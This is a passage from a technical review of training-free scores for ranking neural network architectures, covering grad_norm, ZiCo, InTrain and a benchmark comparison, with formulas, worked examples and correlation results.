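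A measure of trainability also has little to detect among these candidates, because batch normalisation and the residual blocks in the benchmark's fixed outer structure prevent most severe failures. Even the network with 60.02% accuracy trained successfully, since guessing among 100 classes gives 1%. A vanishing gradient can identify a network that will not train at all, but the task here is mostly to rank trainable networks by accuracy.

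Finally, these benchmark comparisons correlate grad_norm with test accuracy, which depends on generalisation as well as trainability. None of them tuned a learning rate for each architecture and measured how fast its training loss fell. The poor correlations therefore show that grad_norm is a bad tool for choosing architectures, but they are only weak evidence about whether it predicts trainability.

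### ZiCo: gradients that agree between batches

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ZiCo*, argued that a large gradient is useful only if it is consistent across the data. Their score compares the mean of each weight's absolute gradient over several batches with its standard deviation:

ZiCo = Σ_l ln( Σ_i mean|g_i| / std|g_i| )

where the inner sum runs over the weights of layer l. Two batches are enough in practice. If a weight's absolute gradients are 0.3 and 0.1, the mean is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the ratio is 2. If they are 0.21 and 0.19, the ratio is 20. Multiplying the loss by ten changes nothing, and neither does moving a factor between ReLU layers, so ZiCo avoids the scale problems of the raw norm.

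To justify the method, Li, Yang and colleagues started with linear regression and proved an upper bound on the loss after one gradient step that is lower when the mean gradient across examples is larger. Another bound is lower when the gradient's variance is smaller, given a suitable learning rate. For a two-layer ReLU network, they derived a similar result from the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel.

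The score follows this theory only loosely. The regression result uses the average of signed gradients, while ZiCo averages their absolute values. If a weight has gradients of 0.2 on one batch and −0.2 on the next, they cancel and give no net update, but they count as perfectly consistent under ZiCo. The ReLU theorem concerns the spread of gradients during training, whereas ZiCo measures their spread between batches at initialisation. In the experiment testing the theorem, networks trained on MNIST for one pass through the data at a learning rate of 10⁻⁸ had a lower training loss when their gradients varied less. Such small steps hardly change the weights, so the result may mostly reflect differences in the initial loss.

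ZiCo also grows with network size. Suppose a network has 20 layers of 10,000 weights, each with a ratio of 2. Its score is 20 × ln 20,000, or about 198. Doubling the widths raises the score by 14%, and doubling the number of layers raises it by 100%.

In practice, ZiCo was a clear improvement on both parameter count and grad_norm. Its rank correlations on the three NAS-Bench-201 datasets were 0.80, 0.81 and 0.79, compared with 0.75, 0.73 and 0.69 for parameter count and about 0.6 for grad_norm. Li, Yang and colleagues then searched for an ImageNet network under a limit of 450 million operations. ZiCo's choice reached 78.1% accuracy, and parameter count's choice reached only 63.5%. Parameter count is an unusually weak baseline here, probably because maximising parameters under a fixed computing budget favours layers that have many weights but process small images. It did better in the search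 by Li, Hoang and colleagues, where it came within two points of a method that trains during the search.

### InTrain: active dimensions times gradient health

*InTrain* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) combines a measure of the forward pass with one of the backward pass. The paper cites dynamical isometry as part of its motivation, but its score does not use the singular values of a Jacobian.

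The forward part estimates how many dimensions the activations of each layer occupy. It uses the participation ratio of the eigenvalues λ_i of the activations' covariance matrix:

PR = (Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i²

This is 4 for the eigenvalues (1, 1, 1, 1) and 1 for (4, 0, 0, 0). The forward score γ is the sum of ln PR over the layers. The backward part gives each group of weights a gradient health, which is the standard deviation of its gradient entries divided by the largest absolute entry, and adds these up to give o. For L layers, the full score is

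InTrain = γ (1 + o)/ln(L + 1)

A single batch of random noise with random labels is enough to compute it.

Gradient health measures how evenly the gradient is spread within a layer, but not how large it is. For 10,000 normally distributed entries, the health is about 0.25 whether a typical entry is 1 or one millionth. A vanishing gradient therefore does not lower the score, although Zhou and colleagues introduce gradient health to address vanishing and exploding gradients. Dividing by ln(L + 1) is meant to make networks of different depths comparable, but it corrects too little. If every layer has one group of weights with a health of 0.25 and the same participation ratio, going from 20 to 40 layers triples the score.

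InTrain nevertheless ranked networks well. Its correlations on the three NAS-Bench-201 datasets were all about 0.86, compared with 0.72 to 0.80 for FLOPs and 0.42 to 0.45 for grad_norm. The correlations for each part alone were nearly as high, at 0.82 for the forward part and 0.83 for the backward part. On ImageNet, the search found a network with 78.9% accuracy under the limit of 450 million operations.

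### A common protocol for all scores

These comparisons are hard to combine because the results for a given score vary between papers. On NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10, the reported correlation for grad_norm is 0.58 in the paper that introduced it, 0.63 in the ZiCo paper and 0.44 in the InTrain paper. In *CoRA-NAS*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore recomputed most of the scores in September 2026, but took some entries for TransNAS, a benchmark with several vision tasks, from earlier work. They did not include InTrain. The table shows some of their average rank correlations.

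| Score | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 | TransNAS | Widths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| grad_norm | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| SNIP | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| GraSP | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| ZiCo | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

Parameter count beat grad_norm in all four spaces. *CoRA-NAS* concludes that no single score robustly beats parameter and FLOP counts across both spaces that vary in structure and spaces that vary in size.

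This conclusion applies less fully to ZiCo, whose average correlation was higher than that of parameter count in every column, though only slightly where only widths vary. On NAS-Bench-201, ZiCo ranked the whole benchmark better than parameter count but was no better at finding the top networks. When each score picked from random samples of 3,000 networks, the choices of ZiCo and parameter count both averaged 70.73% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while those of grad_norm averaged 61.41%. The best networks reached 73.37%.

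A small amount of training helped more. *CoRA-NAS* combines five existing scores, then corrects the ranking using the early learning curves of some of the candidates. On NAS-Bench-201, it trained 1,000 networks for 30 of the usual 200 passes through the data, which took about 1% of the computation needed to train every network in the benchmark fully. The chosen network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 71.09% with the combined scores alone to 73.32%, almost the best possible. For recurrent language models, the best initial score had a correlation of only 0.31 with final performance, compared with about 0.92 for the validation loss over the first eight passes through the data.
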